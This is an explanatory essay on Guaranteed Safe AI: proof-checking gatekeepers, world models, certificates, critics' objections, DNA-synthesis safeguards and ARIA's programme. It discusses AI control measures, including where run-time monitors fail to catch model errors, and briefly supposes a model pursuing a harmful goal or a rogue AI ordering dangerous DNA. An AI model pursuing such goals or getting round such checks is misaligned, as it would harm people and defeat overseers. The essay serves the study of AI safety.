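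Abate, Giacobbe and their colleague Diptarko Roy have developed supermartingales for omega-regular properties, which include everything linear temporal logic can express. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) cites that work along with several of the group's other recent papers on learned proofs. This progress widens the range of rules that certificates can cover, rather than the size of the systems. The journal version of the neural supermartingale paper, published in April 2026 with Safeguarded AI credited among its funders, still reports benchmark results only for networks of at most four neurons.

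### Weights, outputs and the gatekeeper

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave feedback on the position paper, objects that the weights of large AI models are intractable for formal verification. Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does, and a large language model has billions of them. The results from Abate's group are consistent with his objection, since their solvers already struggle with a handful of variables and a dozen neurons.

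Omohundro replies that a gatekeeper checks a model's outputs, not its weights. It lets an output take effect only after the output's proof has passed a check. If a huge model that nobody understands designs a small controller for the warehouse robot and supplies a certificate for it, the gatekeeper only has to check the certificate. Even if the model made a mistake or pursued a harmful goal, any controller that passed the check would still satisfy the specification in the world model.

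This is a good reply, and the Oxford methods already work this way on a small scale. The solver's check doesn't depend on how the learner produced its guess, so a frontier model could replace the learner without weakening the guarantee. The frontier model might also propose much better certificates, such as the exponential one for repulse100.

But the reply helps only when the output is simple enough to verify. If the output is another large neural network, the original problem returns. If it is a plan for a national power grid, the proof has to cover thousands of interacting variables, far more than the eight in the group's largest benchmark. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests splitting such systems into parts, proving a property of each part and combining the results. This works best when engineers designed the system in separable parts, which is more often true of power grids than of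 trained networks.

### AI that writes the proofs

In 2024, "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. It forecast that AI could do much of this work at close to expert level. It proposed training two models together, one to translate informal mathematics into a formal language and one to prove the results. A proof checker would show which attempts succeeded. The models would be trained only on mathematics and computer science, so they would learn little about the outside world and have little scope to seek power in it.

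The forecast about ability has held up very well. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and computer proof checkers accepted formal versions of some of the proofs. The safety part of the plan has fared less well, because some of these proofs came from general-purpose models with broad knowledge of the outside world. The proofs are just as reliable, since a checker rejects a bad proof whatever its source, but people who use the strongest provers can't assume those systems are harmless in other respects.

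Strong provers could also make certificates practical for larger systems. A solver's work tends to grow quickly with the size of the system, while a mathematical argument can exploit the system's structure. The calculation for the walker takes one line whether the unsafe position is 10 or 10 million. If AI can find similar arguments for power grids or aircraft, it may certify systems far too large for the solvers in Abate's experiments. Success with famous conjectures makes this more plausible but isn't direct evidence, because engineering models are full of irregular detail that conjectures usually lack.

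It is less clear that better provers will help with the weights of large models. A conjecture in pure mathematics often takes a few lines to state, whereas a formal claim about a trained network has to include all its weights. Such a claim may have no short proof, and it may be false. Even for a well-structured system, a flawless proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate.

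## World models and the dispute over feasibility

Before a verifier can prove anything about the warehouse robot, someone has to describe the floor, the wheels and the people nearby in mathematical terms. Under Definition 3.1, this world model should cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than will actually occur. The certificate methods of Abate's group assume that such a model already exists, and the part of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* about world models cites none of his papers. Critics of GS AI have concentrated on the world model because a proof can't correct a mistake in the model it is based on.

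### Six levels of world model

The authors rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator predicts what will happen.
- Level 2: a learned system generates causal models with probabilities, and people check whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed.
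- Level 3: human experts audit the causal models in full.
- Level 4: someone proves that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a model, but for opposite reasons. A programmer might prove from the code alone that the robot's software never requests a speed above 1 metre per second, whatever the warehouse is like. Nobody could prove from the code alone that the robot never falls down the stairs, because in some possible world the floor gives way.

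"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" puts hand-written models, such as those behind aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because engineers usually test and audit such models without deriving them from physics. For economies or ecosystems, which are too complex to model by hand, language models could write the model as a readable program. Another option is a learner that keeps many theories and weighs them by the evidence, which makes it less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation. Weighing the theories exactly takes far too much computation, so the paper relies on approximations that improve with more computation.

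Human behaviour is especially difficult to model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" notes that an accurate model of it would itself be a general AI, and expresses doubt that anyone could also make such a model readable. The paper instead proposes nondeterminism, which means leaving open which of a set of behaviours will occur, without giving them probabilities. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

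Suppose the robot must stop before it touches a worker. The model might let workers walk in any direction, at any moment, at up to 2 metres per second. If the robot needs half a second to stop, a worker can come at most 1 metre closer in that time. The robot therefore meets the rule if it brakes whenever somebody comes within 1 metre plus its own stopping distance. The proof doesn't require a model of workers' psychology, so it covers workers who are tired, distracted or malicious.

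This works because walkers have a top speed, but no comparable limit applies to what a person might do after reading a message. A model that includes every possible response includes the reader doing something terrible, so no message would pass the safety check. Approving useful messages requires ruling out some responses, and that still takes knowledge of psychology.

### When the model is slightly wrong

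*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a simple formula for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. (Strictly, ε has to hold at each step given that the model has been right so far. Otherwise the floor is 1 − nε, which reaches zero after 1,000 steps.)

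Engineers still have to estimate ε, which the formula doesn't provide. The obvious way is to count how often the model's predictions fail, but then the 3/n rule for testing applies again. To raise the lower bound to 99.9% over 1,000 steps, an engineer needs an ε of one in a million, which takes about three million steps without a failed prediction. GS AI was supposed to avoid testing on that scale. It still helps, because a failed prediction about a wheel's grip need not harm anyone, and engineers can reuse a well-tested model of the floor for every robot that drives on it.

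A small error in a single number can also make a certificate's bound wrong. For the walker from the discussion of verifiers, which steps up with probability 0.4, the certificate 1.5^(x−10) proved that the risk of reaching position 10 is at most 3.9%. But if the true probability of a step up is 0.45, the risk is 7.7%, about twice the certified bound. The proof contains no mistake, and a checker would accept it again, because it is about a walker that steps up with probability 0.4.

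This error is easy to make. An engineer who counts 40 upward steps in 100 would estimate a probability of 0.4, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points each way, and 0.45 is well within that margin.

The engineer can make the model sound again by allowing the probability to take any value from 0.40 to 0.45 at each step. The old certificate then fails, because its average rises when the probability is 0.45. The function (11/9)^(x−10) works, since its average stays level at 0.45 and falls at anything lower, but it guarantees only that the risk is at most 20%. A better certificate, which uses the fact that the walker is permanently safe at 0, lowers this bound to 7.7%. No certificate can do better, because the risk is 7.7% if the probability is 0.45 at every step. Allowing this range instead of exactly 0.40 therefore more than triples the best provable bound, from 2.2% to 7.7%.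 If the model allows anything up to 0.6, the best bound is still sound, but at 57% it is too high to be useful.

### Two critics

Ammann has singled out two critiques of GS AI as the most substantive, one by Andrew Dickson and one by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson's argument, from 2024, runs roughly as follows:

1. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about a physical system needs rules that capture the system. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules.
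2. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs detailed data about the starting state. For human bodies and brains, nobody has such data or will have it soon.
3. AI will speed up the proving, but there is little sign that it will soon supply the missing models and measurements.
4. So near-term guarantees will cover only rough approximations of the world over short periods, and they won't cover the threats people fear most.

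To support the first premise, Dickson uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified properties of the landing software, but nothing about the landing itself. One analysis Dickson cites attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would leave the other four-fifths. For the second premise, Dickson cites a multi-year Google effort that mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes part of this in a footnote, which says that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

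Dickson adds that if proofs of physical safety were practical, they would be worth so much money that we should already see examples. A proof about a machine also doesn't establish that a particular physical machine matches the one the proof describes.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, tells advocates of GS AI that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He says someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather that time went into working out directly what could go wrong.

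He attended the workshop where the authors drafted the paper, and they offered him co-authorship. He declined because he disagreed with many of its central claims, although he supported the research as one part of a varied portfolio. He later called the agenda "vaporware" and complained that its advocates cite narrow, well-understood domains to argue that it is feasible, but near-future general AI to argue that it is necessary. That complaint seems fair, even if the two arguments often come from different people.

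### What the defenders answer

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to Hatfield-Dodds, because a regulator can challenge a written claim that the wheels slip at most twice in a thousand steps, but can hardly challenge an assumption hidden in training data. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes a similar case for formal methods in general, in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and a machine checks the long, mechanical part.

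Even a short specification can be wrong. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in a public dispute with the developers of the cryptographic library libcrux, reported three bugs in the library's verified code. It located two of them in the mathematical specification. A proof that the code matches the specification does not protect against such errors. Quinn Dougherty writes in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* that proofs give assurance that an implementation matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

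The same reply is weaker against Dickson because, although everybody makes assumptions, some people need stronger ones than others. A developer who promises a one-in-a-million bound needs a much more accurate model than one who promises to test carefully and stop at the first sign of trouble.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that an AI able to endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, so are accurate world models. But an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong, using a model that people can audit.

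Ammann answers Dickson more directly with sound over-approximation, which uses a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Such a model can guarantee that a room stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. This answers Dickson's first premise wherever people know reliable limits, such as a worker's top speed. It also answers the second, because a verifier can cover a whole range of starting states at once, as the barrier certificates of Abate's group do. The resulting bound is weaker, however, and for a human body the reliable limits may be too wide to guarantee anything useful.

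One of Ammann's examples shows that a model can easily be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot plays well, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs' behaviour can differ from that of real rubber.

Ammann relies on run-time monitoring to handle the remaining errors. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and hands control to a simple backup system if they disagree. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks that condition, so monitoring is useful even with a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but goes too far in thinking that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring is limited, however, by how long an error takes to detect. If the robot's wheels slip twice as far as the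 model allows, a monitor can detect this immediately and stop the robot. If the walker's upward probability is 0.45 instead of 0.40, a monitor would need hundreds of steps to detect the difference, and a typical walk lasts about ten. It would have to pool many walks, some of which would already have ended in danger.

Ammann also suggests verifying only a short stretch at a time. In one such design, an advanced controller may act only while a cautious backup controller could still bring the system to safety, so the verifier only has to look a couple of steps ahead. This makes the proofs much easier but doesn't by itself stop doubts about the model from accumulating. With ε = 0.001, the floor for ten steps is 99%, but a hundred ten-step stretches in a row bring it back to 37%. Short horizons help in the long run only if somebody finds and fixes errors between stretches.

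These replies do little to weaken Dickson's conclusion about the near term. Ammann accepts that GS AI suits domains with solid science and without chaotic dynamics, but argues that there are more such domains than people think.

### DNA synthesis as a test case

Both sides of the dispute use the example of machines that make DNA to order, which could help someone build a dangerous virus. Much of the dispute arises because the defenders have proposed several different guarantees.

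The most ambitious example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative bound. Its world model would be "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Dickson replies that this would require simulating an entire human body over years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. Responding to a related proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, Hatfield-Dodds said that proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

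Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark proposed having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, not computing which sequences are safe. The machine would provably make only sequences on the list. This version does not depend on Dickson's premises about biology, because the proof only has to show that the machine checks each sequence against the list and that nobody can tamper with the machine. It still fits Hatfield-Dodds's description, since the hard problem has moved to the board. The move is worthwhile here because a rogue AI could no longer order arbitrary sequences. But the list would block new sequences, which many researchers need, and the board would have to consider whether someone could join permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence.

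Ammann's proposal lies in between. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one would check every pair of a viral protein and a human cell-surface protein, and rule out that any pair lets the virus in. With ten viral proteins and 3,000 human surface proteins, that means 30,000 small calculations, far less computation than simulating a body. Ammann concedes that the full plan is too hard for current capabilities and that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

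This is the best reply to Dickson's demand for a whole-body simulation, which would be more precise than a safety bound requires. But it covers only one route to harm. DNA can also encode a toxin that bacteria produce, and a toxin doesn't need a virus to carry it into a cell. A model that leaves out such routes is not a sound over-approximation of harmful DNA, no matter how carefully someone checks the pairs. The critics are therefore right for now about the ambitious version, while the permitted list is feasible but guarantees much less.

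The strong claim that critics dispute appears in Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*. He gave a designer pandemic as an example of what guardrails must prevent, and said he wanted such harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics.

### A bet on a lock

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), an essay with the same title as Tegmark's talk, listed projects that could advance the agenda. One was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called it a compact test of the whole approach and offered to bet that either nobody would attempt it or the attempt would fail. A co-author of the position paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. At those odds, the bet is worthwhile for Hatfield-Dodds only if he thinks his chance of losing is below about 9%.

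He wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design that rules out picking, or if nobody has made at least three matching copies. If the locks exist, experts get the design in advance and have until the end of 2027 to pick one. He loses if credible attempts fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone made the locks, each side gives half its stake to charity. The first deadline is the end of this month, so the bet is still open.

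A lock is a very favourable case for GS AI because it has few parts, all rigid, and involves no biology. Even so, the bettors soon ran into the problem of specification when another participant asked whether opening the lock with a strange custom device would count as picking it.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was a much larger attempt at a demonstration. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. One strand would build the tools, another would train specialised AI to use them, and a third would apply them to real systems.

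In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had exceeded expectations, so general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into the tools. It later also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, and Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service. It said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

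In his revised thesis for ARIA, from May 2026, Ammann says international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely to come in time. He proposes instead to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July was for teams to build and verify security-critical components, and for other teams to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because much of a program's world consists of other programs, which engineers can describe exactly. An earlier American military programme had shown that verified software could withstand sustained attack, even on a manned helicopter. The main obstacle was the effort the proofs required, and AI has reduced it. *libshrincs* (2026) is a cryptographic library written by hand in C. Its developers set out to learn whether machine-checked proofs of correctness and security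 were practical for such code. They report that this would have been prohibitively difficult before the language models of 2026.

ARIA gave the pace of AI and the state of international politics as its reasons for the change of course, and it has not reported that modelling the physical world failed. The change therefore does not show that Dickson was right, but it did remove the round of physical demonstrations that could have proved Dickson wrong. Some earlier projects continue. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with industrial partners to build and test applications.

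The revised thesis incorporates some of the critics' points. It predicts that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. It also lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, which was one of Dickson's objections in 2024.
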